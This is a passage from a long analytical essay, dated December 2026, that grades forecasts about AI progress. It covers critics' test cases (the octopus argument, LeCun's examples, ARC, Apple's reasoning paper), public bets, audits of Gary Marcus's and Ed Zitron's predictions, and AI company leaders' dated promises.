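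Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their conversation without seeing anything they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, and its replies were useless.

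Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, so it no longer works as a test. The octopus also had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models learned from a large part of the internet, where many people have described bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller underestimated how much useful behavior a system could learn from text.

No answer from a system could refute their claim about meaning, because under their definition a system trained only on text doesn't learn meaning, however good its answers are. The claim also no longer applies neatly to the leading models, which developers train on images and human feedback as well as text. It is useful as an argument about what "understanding" should mean, but a grader of forecasts should leave it out.

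Yann LeCun's prediction was much easier to prove wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move with the table, but LeCun said he believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Models that OpenAI released later that year could correctly answer what would happen to the object. This is one of the clearest misses by any critic, because LeCun specified the fact, the training method and the result, and said "never".

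In 2023 LeCun tried a harder puzzle, which was a better test of reasoning than the table example. Seven gears are arranged in a ring so that each meshes with both its neighbors. Meshed gears turn in opposite directions, which is impossible all the way around a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can move. GPT-4 tended to get this wrong when people simply asked it, but a user got the correct answer by telling it to think carefully and adding that LeCun doubted it could.

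LeCun argues more broadly that a machine needs to learn from video and physical action to understand the world as well as an animal does. Answering questions about tables and gears doesn't settle whether he is right. But he meant his examples to show that a model's text would reveal its lack of this experience, and in those cases it soon stopped doing so.

### ARC

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a test that lasted longer. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A high score on a familiar kind of problem may only reflect practice, so he wanted problems nobody could practice for. Each task in his benchmark, ARC, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find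 most of the tasks fairly easy.

Language models did very badly on this test for five years. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%, although models had improved enormously on other tests between those two releases. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organizers' cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

Chollet acknowledged o3's result as a real breakthrough. It also supported part of his argument, because he had maintained that enlarging a model and its training data would not be enough for tasks like these, and o3 was a reasoning model, not just a larger one. Enthusiasts who expected ARC to be beaten within a few years were right, but Chollet had a good case about how it would happen, at least up to GPT-4o.

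He and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models first scored in the low single digits and passed 80% within about a year. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players must explore to find the goal. At launch, people could solve all the games, while leading models scored below 1%. A low score at launch is weak evidence that a benchmark will stay hard for long, since ARC-AGI-2 also started near zero.

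Chollet has given a reasonable rule for when to stop writing new tests, which is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Critics could complain that he writes a new test whenever AI passes the old one, but the time each test lasts is itself a measurement, which makes the series more useful than any single version. The first lasted about five years and the second about one.

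### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 need 1,023.

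Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles and worse on moderately hard ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, both solved almost none. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models began to write less, although they hadn't reached their length limits. Giving them the correct algorithm hardly helped. Marcus called the paper a potential knockout blow to the idea that language models lead directly to AGI.

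Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that a full list of moves for the largest Hanoi puzzles wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that the models could write a short program that generated the solution. Apple had also counted the models' answers as failures on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs of travelers can't all get across in a boat that holds three people.

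Lawsen's paper began partly as a joke and had mistakes of its own. Its objection about length also doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the experiments with corrections. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even though eight disks require only 255 moves.

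Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p and can't repair mistakes, it completes n moves with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy, it has a 36% chance of finishing 1,023 moves. LeCun has used the same formula to argue that language models are doomed on long tasks. The formula's weak point is its assumption that mistakes can't be repaired, because a system that checks its work can catch an error before it spreads.

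Meyerson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, asked a language model for each move several times, and chose among its answers by vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Apple's researchers had found a real weakness in models that work alone through a long list of steps, but this was poor evidence for a permanent limit on what people can build with those models. It also provided little evidence about whether the models' reasoning was an "illusion", since most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

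### What survives of the reliability complaint

Marcus's most durable complaint is that language models do hard things well and then fail at something easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that at least one model had got wrong. Marcus and Davis had filtered their GPT-3 prompts in a similar way, so both sets are harder for AI than a random set of easy questions would be.

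The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 86%. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. Even rare errors add up for a company that runs the same task thousands of times.

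Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. In 2020 Marcus had complained about failures on short passages of text, which are now much less common. A weaker form of his general point about reliability still has support, but most of the failures on this exam were of a different kind from those he listed.

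### The bets and their terms

A critic who publishes a list of failures decides afterward what a later success means. A bet prevents this because both sides have to agree beforehand on the wording, the deadline and usually a judge. The odds also give some indication of a bettor's confidence. A person who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, the point at which he would break even.

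| People | What AI has to do | Stakes | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Alexander (for) and a reader, Vitor (against) | Draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly | $100 each | June 1, 2025 | Alexander won |
| Matthew Barnett (for) and Bryan Caplan (against) | Earn A's on five of six economics exams | $500 each | January 2029 | GPT-4 earned an A on one exam in March 2023 |
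| Eliezer Yudkowsky (at least 16%) and Paul Christiano (under 8%) | Reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | No money | 2025 contest | AI did it in July 2025 |
| Miles Brundage (for) and Gary Marcus (against) | Be able to do eight of ten listed tasks | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000, to charity | End of 2027 | Open |
| Gary Marcus's offer to Elon Musk | Be able to do three of five listed tasks | $100,000, later $500,000 | 2029 | Musk didn't take it up |

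### Alexander's early victory

The image bet began with a disagreement over DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that drew pictures from written descriptions but mixed up their parts. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would take a real model of the world, while Alexander thought a slightly better language model would fix most of it. They agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

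Alexander (2025) recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, he announced that he had won, based on Google Imagen's pictures of a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer with a red basketball. Readers protested. Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labeling company, had his staff grade the images, and they accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

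Chen's team graded newer images in January 2024 and gave them two out of five. This infuriated traders on prediction markets, who had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 62%. By December 2024 Alexander thought that Imagen 3 had reached three out of five, but he couldn't reach Chen for a ruling. Another observer, in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, found the model's pictures fairly convincing and called Chen a very strict grader. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first try, and Gwern ruled for Alexander, which required counting the basketball as red, given the yellowish tint of the whole picture.

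Clear terms therefore didn't prevent an argument, but they limited it to bells and basketballs, and by the deadline it no longer affected the outcome. Alexander was right about the result but much too optimistic about how soon it would come. When he made the bet, he said he expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research".

The terms also favored Alexander by allowing ten attempts. If each image has a 7% chance of being entirely correct, the chance that at least one of ten will be correct is about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). A model could therefore win the bet for him while failing on more than nine images out of ten. ChatGPT didn't need the extra attempts, but a narrow win in 2024 would have shown only that a model could sometimes follow the instructions, and Vitor had denied a stronger claim than that. Alexander also reports that the 2025 model still failed on a more complicated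 prompt.

### Exams and the Olympiad

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who had won a long series of public bets, gave ChatGPT one of his midterms in January 2023, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades but were right about GPT-4.

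One exam doesn't settle a bet on six exams, but the speed of the change matters more than the formal result, since Caplan had thought six years was safe. The bet also shows a weakness in how people choose judges, because Caplan graded the answers himself. There's little reason to doubt the A, which he gave against his own interest, but a low grade would have been less convincing.

Yudkowsky expected AI to improve in larger jumps than Christiano did. After a long debate in 2021, they settled on the Olympiad as one of the few near-term questions on which their forecasts differed. Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the result as a hit because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 in July 2025, which met the gold-medal standard.

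Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought gold was unlikely. Taking their figures as 16% and 8%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, which would move an undecided reader from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favor, which would have moved the same reader to only 52% confidence in Christiano's view. The two forecasts were too close together for a single bet to shift a reader much more than that.

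Christiano would have done better on a different question about the same contest. He had also given less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025. Gemini earned its score by solving five of the six problems, and it missed the last one, which was the hardest.

### Marcus and Brundage

The most ambitious bet dates from December 30, 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus took the tasks from his own earlier lists and left out anything that needs a robot:

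- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the New York Times, with nothing made up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
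- write Pulitzer-caliber books
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to manage at least one of these three even if it manages all the others. If all ten tasks were equally likely and independent, Brundage would need about an 89% chance on each to break even at these odds. That is very high for a Nobel-caliber discovery, and one reader told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance.

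Both men have pledged to give their money away whatever happens, so the bet decides only which charity receives it. Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence. The bet therefore gives a rough minimum for how confident Brundage was, but very little evidence of how confident Marcus was.

At the end of 2025, Marcus reported that each system had solved at most four tasks, and perhaps none. The grader in *2025 in AI predictions* agreed that AI had done fewer than four but thought it might have passed the reading task. On September 2, 2026, Marcus put the number at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026).

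That count may be stricter than the bet. Under the terms, AI gets credit for a task if doing it is technically feasible at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide, even if nobody has made AI do it. Most of the task descriptions also contain a word such as "reliably", "engaging" or "caliber", which the judges have broad discretion to interpret. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, is a hard case. The result is surely important enough, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help is too much.

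The mathematics task shows how hard it is to remove such doubts. The original wording required AI to translate "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected, Marcus and Brundage limited the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics. They also set a test of 20 papers from different areas, all of which AI must get right. AI may also have to read some extra pages from other papers, but the terms don't yet set a maximum number.

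### The bet that Musk didn't take

Four of those ten tasks go back to a list from 2022. After Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to understand films, understand novels, work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write bug-free code or translate proofs. He offered to bet Musk $100,000, with Musk winning if AI managed three of the five. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, announced that others had raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk didn't answer.

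This list looks riskier for Marcus than the bet with Brundage. AI has to do only three of the five tasks, so it can fail the kitchen task, and it has two more years. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three before 2030, with 99% for the novel task and 90% for the proofs task. If AI does three, Marcus will have been wrong about most of the list, even if he wins the bet with Brundage.

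In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. He said this was only a clarification, since three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". That's a fair reading of a bet about general intelligence, but it makes the condition harder to meet. Nobody had accepted the offer, so he could add the requirement without anyone's consent.

Musk may have believed his own forecasts and still ignored the offer. Wadhwa and Marcus called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, and a public loss would have hurt him more than a win would have helped. Marcus has since offered him a million dollars on each of two later predictions and again got no reply. Bets tend to come from people who are willing to have their forecasts checked, such as Alexander and Brundage, so the record of settled bets leaves out many of the boldest forecasts.

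## Audits of what two leading critics published

Bets cover only a small part of what critics predict. Gary Marcus and Ed Zitron have both written a great deal about AI, and in 2026 two people tried to grade many more of their predictions. Dave Goldblatt had AI models score nearly four years of Marcus's newsletter and found him right more often than wrong. Dan Luu checked a selection of Zitron's predictions and found almost all of them wrong. The audits' methods differ too much to tell which man is the better forecaster.

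### 2,218 claims by Marcus

Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026) covers 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. Anthropic's model Claude scored each of the 2,218 claims extracted from the posts against the evidence as of March 2. As a more conservative check, ChatGPT compared 164 themes in the posts with AI companies' own documentation.

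Marcus was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault, such as a security weakness, and least accurate when he predicted a financial crash or argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He made the argument about deep learning more often even as the evidence against it grew. In a discussion on the forum frontpage, Goldblatt reported that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble were contradicted.

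The 63 bubble claims barely affect the overall result, because every claim has equal weight and they make up less than 3% of the total. About 26 of them were contradicted. If all 63 had been, the share of contradicted claims in the whole dataset would have risen by less than two percentage points. Yet a reader deciding whether to invest in an AI company would care more about the bubble claims than about most of the others.

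Many of the claims that counted in Marcus's favor were also too easy to get right. One forum reader found that the supported claims included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" and that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was not sentient. These are opinions or descriptions, and few of Marcus's opponents would dispute them. Another reader suggested grading chains of claims, so that a true statement would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. That would test his arguments better, but the grader would have to decide which statements support which conclusions.

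Repetition is also a problem. Marcus has complained about hallucinations for years, so the 120 claims must include many versions of that complaint. If every pair of claims had a correlation of, say, 0.5, then by the formula applied earlier to Kurzweil, all 120 would carry about as much information as two independent claims.

No human checked the verdicts, and Claude didn't record its reasons or sources. For example, it marked as supported a claim that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" misleads drivers and could cause deaths. When a reader asked why, Goldblatt pointed to federal investigations of crashes, but the dataset doesn't cite them. He agreed that the dataset was closer to a "structured first draft" than a final verdict, and invited readers to check claims for themselves. One replied that Goldblatt was asking other people to do work he should have done first. A useful check would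 have taken fairly little work, since having a person review the verdicts on 200 randomly chosen claims would have measured the share of verdicts that were right to within about seven percentage points.

Readers also objected to having AI models judge claims about AI. If Claude favors the industry that produced it, Marcus's actual record is better than the dataset suggests. But Claude may also have accepted almost any plausible sentence, which would make his record look too good. Giving a model the opposite of each claim in a separate run, much like the blind test proposed for Kurzweil's predictions, would have helped distinguish between these two errors.

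The dataset is useful for finding out what Marcus wrote about and how often. It is a weak measure of how well he forecasts, because it mixes predictions with descriptions and nobody has checked the scoring.

### Marcus's count for 2025

Marcus's own predictions for 2025 are easier to judge because he published them as a list sorted by confidence. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* lists 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Someone 95% sure of each would expect to get about 16 right, so by his own count he was very well calibrated.

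Calibration doesn't show that the predictions were difficult, though, and most of them weren't.

| How likely it was to fail | Marcus's high-confidence predictions for 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Nearly safe | No AGI; continuing unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors (three predictions); little US regulation; AI safety institutes with little legal power; no robot close to Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*; OpenAI previewing products long before general release; few radiologists replaced; copyright lawsuits; rising power use; less than 10% of the workforce replaced |
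| Some real risk | No system doing more than four of the ten tasks in the bet with Brundage; modest or no profits from AI models; agents far from reliable; driverless cars limited to a modest number of cities |
| Several claims in one | He stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI announced o3 |

Nine of Marcus's 17 predictions for 2025 were that something would "continue". A forecaster who expected 2025 to resemble 2024 would have done almost as well. An informed person who gave the 12 nearly safe predictions a 98% chance each and the other five 70% each would have expected about 15 to come true, so Marcus's 16 hits show very little special insight.

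Marcus's prediction of "No AGI" was correct, but it was bold only in comparison with Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025, which was wrong. Even among AI Digest's worried respondents, only half expected human-level machines by 2030. One of Marcus's readers made a similar point about jobs, saying that replacing even 5% of workers in a single year would be massive.

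The prediction about the ten tasks was the best on the list because it was specific and could easily have failed. The prediction about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was riskier than it looks, but Marcus made an exception for "very narrow use cases". If programming counts as narrow, he excluded the work at which agents have done best.

The 16 out of 17 leaves out Marcus's eight less confident predictions. In one of them, he wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In his list for 2026, he still treats that fall as yet to come. He had made a similar mistake a year earlier, when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum. It did, at a valuation of over $150 billion, and he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". These mistakes and the bubble claims in Goldblatt's dataset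 suggest that Marcus is much better at finding faults in AI products than at predicting whether investors will keep funding the companies that make them.

### Do models still invent facts?

Marcus has warned about AI's problems with factual accuracy and reasoning for longer than almost anything else, and he traces these concerns back to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. At the start of 2025, he thought that AI would presumably solve these problems someday, but that current techniques had not been good enough.

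Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

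The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but the rate leaves out every question that the model gets right. Suppose each model answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Astra would then give false answers to about 18 of the other 30, Opus to 15, Carbon to three and Argon to one. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 0%, so a low rate is valuable only if the model also knows a lot.

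These figures support Marcus's claim that hallucinations would persist through 2025, and hallucinations were still common a year later in leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Gemini models guess far less, so the figures don't support the stronger view that all language models must guess this often. The difference suggests that developers can train models to decline to answer when they lack the information, although that is different from giving them better knowledge.

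How much a false answer matters also depends on how easy it is to catch. Luu noted in 2024 that an AI could write fairly good code if it ran the program and revised the code when something failed. A lawyer who asks an AI for a precedent has no equally quick automatic test of whether the argument is sound. Marcus's complaint therefore still matters a great deal in some kinds of work but much less in others.

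### Marcus's predictions for 2026

Marcus expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate because he thought the field had become more open-minded and so harder to predict. He included this expectation among his predictions, so it will be correct if the others fail.

His first prediction was that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027. By early December 2026, he looked right about 2026, but that verdict depended more on the definition of AGI than it had in January. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, while leading models still made mistakes on pictures that people find easy.

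Marcus predicted that household robots would be "all demo and very little product". He gave no sales figure, so either side could cite a company that sold a few thousand robots as evidence. He also expected more work on world models, which represent how an environment behaves, and on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with rule-based methods. Researchers would almost certainly have done more of both in any year. A reader in the frontpage discussion argued that coding agents are already neurosymbolic, because they connect a language model to ordinary programs that run and check its work. If that's right, Marcus deserves credit for favoring the combination, but language models turned out to be a much more useful part of it than he expected.

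Marcus's political prediction did better. He wrote that the backlash against AI would grow and that AI would be a midterm election issue for the first time. On November 3, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Marcus also wrote that Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI, a prediction that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

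Marcus's financial prediction looks worst. He wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", when Wall Street began to lose confidence in generative AI. On November 5, 2026, after a sharp fall in the markets, he announced that the bubble "may finally have popped". Two weeks later Anthropic went public, and its value reached about $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). That was several times its value in 2025. Marcus had allowed for valuations to "go up before they fall", so he can still claim that 2025 was the beginning of the end. That caveat makes the prediction very hard to disprove, but investors have so far behaved as if it were wrong.

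### Luu's audit of Zitron

Zitron's writing is harder to sample because his newsletter, which reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, often runs to many thousands of words an issue. Luu began with a Reddit post, from a forum for AI enthusiasts, that mocked Zitron's record, but worried that the poster had picked the worst examples. So Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favoring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu corrected some of ChatGPT's readings, usually ones that would have made Zitron look wrong, and dropped claims that nobody could disprove or that were bound to be true.

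The table gives five of the resulting verdicts, two of which Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, also quotes.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Meta is dying, and Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (November 2024) | Revenue in 2025 rose 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent Alphabet and 17% at Microsoft |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year is absurd | Gemini reached 750 million |
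| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, will sell for a fire-sale price, and even $10 billion isn't plausible | It sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble will pop by the second quarter of 2026 at the latest | It didn't, and Marcus thought it might have popped only in November |
| Hallucinations are as good as they will get, so AI can't get much better (2024) | Luu judged both the prediction and the reason for it wrong |

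The Gemini forecast is the clearest miss. Zitron wrote that Google's target of 500 million users was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over it. Google then beat the target by 50%, reaching 750 million. That doesn't show that Gemini makes money, but Zitron's forecast was about the number of users. His position was also inconsistent, since he had argued that Google was desperately forcing AI into all its products. As one of Luu's readers pointed out, a company willing to do that could reach almost any number of users it liked.

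The details of his argument about the big technology companies were also weak. For Meta, he relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, while Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. For Google, he blamed an executive for making search worse to meet business targets. Luu, who once worked at Google, replied that showing people more confusing advertisements raises revenue, at least for a while, so even if the accusation were true, it wouldn't explain why Google had run out of ways to grow.

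Zitron said Meta was dying. A narrower prediction, that its costs would grow faster than its sales, would have held up much better. In the first half of 2026, Meta's operating profit rose only 10%, a third as fast as its revenue. By Luu's figures, the company kept about 36 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit, down from about 42 cents a year earlier.

Luu also criticizes Zitron's descriptions of the present, although they weren't part of the scoring. In December 2024 Zitron said generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said models were basically the same as a year before. Together, these statements imply almost no progress since late 2023. A forum user, simianwords, points to Zitron's 2024 claim that waiting a year wouldn't truly fix AI video. Luu finds that AI video has since improved enormously and people now use it for a good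 deal of low-budget work.

Some of Zitron's financial figures contain plain mistakes. Luu cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who examined the spreadsheet behind his estimate that Anthropic had earned $3.6 billion in 2025. The spreadsheet counted the first ten days of March twice, treated two autumn months as one, and left out other days. Once Lee corrected these errors, the suspicious gap disappeared.

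Luu thinks the audit almost certainly contains several errors. Luu began it as something to do after four hours' sleep. ChatGPT and Claude found some minor errors before publication. Afterward, a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu would have preferred to have a team of people rate the claims independently, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

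The most important limit of these audits is that neither ChatGPT nor Luu sampled Zitron's predictions at random, so the results can't show what percentage of them failed. The results do show that he was repeatedly wrong about important things while sounding certain, and that would still be true if the audits missed a few correct predictions.

### Zitron's response and the case for him

Zitron doesn't appear to have answered Luu's audit directly. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) reports that when *Vanity Fair* asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. That can't excuse all the errors, because Luu found wrong predictions from as late as November 2025.

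In the same interview, Zitron estimated that without "all of the insane financialization", language models are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was earning $2 billion a month, and Zitron wrote in April that Anthropic's monthly revenue had reached $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion. At those rates, the two companies together would earn more than $50 billion a year. Zitron could answer that much of this is spending by customers who depend on investors' money, and that his estimate excludes such spending. But nobody can test the estimate unless he says how to identify that spending.

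He has been clearer about what a burst bubble would look like. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he describes big technology companies pulling back and AI companies withering because they can't raise money, go public or find a buyer. By that definition, the bubble hadn't burst as of December 2026. OpenAI had announced in March that it had raised $122 billion, Anthropic had gone public, and Cursor had found a buyer at a very high price. All three could still get into trouble.

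Zitron does have defenders. In November 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called his work on AI finances essential reading, even for his critics, when it introduced the podcast *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025). A commenter whom Tsai quotes thinks Zitron is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to earn enough to meet their commitments, and that managers push AI on employees without understanding it. The first claim is still unresolved, and the second is about the present rather than a prediction.

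Zitron's early arguments were also better than his later ones, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026). In 2024 he quoted companies that reported no extra revenue from AI, and made the sensible forecast that AI developers would run out of money unless their products improved a lot. The products did improve, and using a model as capable as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out. Zitron kept his conclusion and began to suggest that the companies were misreporting their revenue, though he conceded that he had no proof.

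According to The Argument, Zitron has overlooked a stronger case for skepticism. He treats heavy users who cost OpenAI more than they pay as evidence that the whole business loses money, even though those users aren't typical. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 than it spent running the model, but not enough to recover the development cost before a newer model replaced it. If competition keeps forcing companies to replace models that quickly, they could attract many paying customers and still go bankrupt. Zitron can't easily make this case because he doesn't accept the revenue figures it depends on.

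### Do Marcus and Zitron represent other critics?

The two audits counted different kinds of claims, so they don't establish that Marcus is reliable and Zitron isn't. Goldblatt included descriptions of AI's current faults, while Luu excluded all descriptions of the present. Goldblatt's method would probably raise Zitron's score, because long newsletters contain many true and uncontroversial statements. Luu's rules would remove much of Marcus's best material, and forecasts about money would make up more of what remained. Marcus might still do better, since he has made more dated predictions and admitted some mistakes, but the gap would be smaller.

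Both men also have unusually large audiences. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that crisp, extreme opinions attract followers and that the attention then pushes writers to become more extreme. If so, the best-known critics will tend to be more confident than the rest, and an audit of them will make critics as a group look worse than they are. The same bias would affect an audit of famous enthusiasts. Heer complains that the media keep choosing Zitron when more careful skeptics are available, and Luu recommends a skeptic with a much smaller following, who writes as whitequark.

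The two men's errors also don't settle the questions they raise. Rogelberg (2026), in *Benchmark’s Bill Gurley*, reports that Gurley, a well-known venture capitalist who has spent his career investing in technology companies, also thinks AI is a bubble, though he doesn't claim that AI is useless. But he too expected a "reset" soon in March 2026, eight months before Anthropic's share sale, so newsletter writers aren't the only people who have called the end of the boom too early.

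## What company leaders promised and when it arrived

AI company leaders should predict dates better than newsletter writers do, because they see new models months before the public and decide how much to spend on the next ones. As a group they have done fairly well. Todd found that over the past 18 months their predicted dates were only slightly too early, while most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The accuracy of individual promises varies much more. One of OpenAI's came true more than a year early, and one of Elon Musk's is almost six years overdue.

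Jessica Taylor, a blogger who used to do AI safety research, collects dated claims about AI every year. Her *2025 in AI predictions* is the source for most of the 2025 claims below, including those by OpenAI, its head Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. "Late" means the thing happened after the deadline. "Missed" means the deadline has passed and it still hasn't happened. If a leader gave a range of dates, the table uses the last one.

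| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | "Digital superintelligence" this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open for a few more weeks, very likely to be missed |
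| Musk, August 2026 | AI able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Late at Anthropic, never shown for the whole industry |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% sure) | March 2029 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI handling most software engineering | January 2027 | Open |
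| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "more significant discoveries" | 2028 or later | Met over a year early |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" developed during Trump's current term | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can think up a new Riemann hypothesis or theory of relativity | 2030 | Open |
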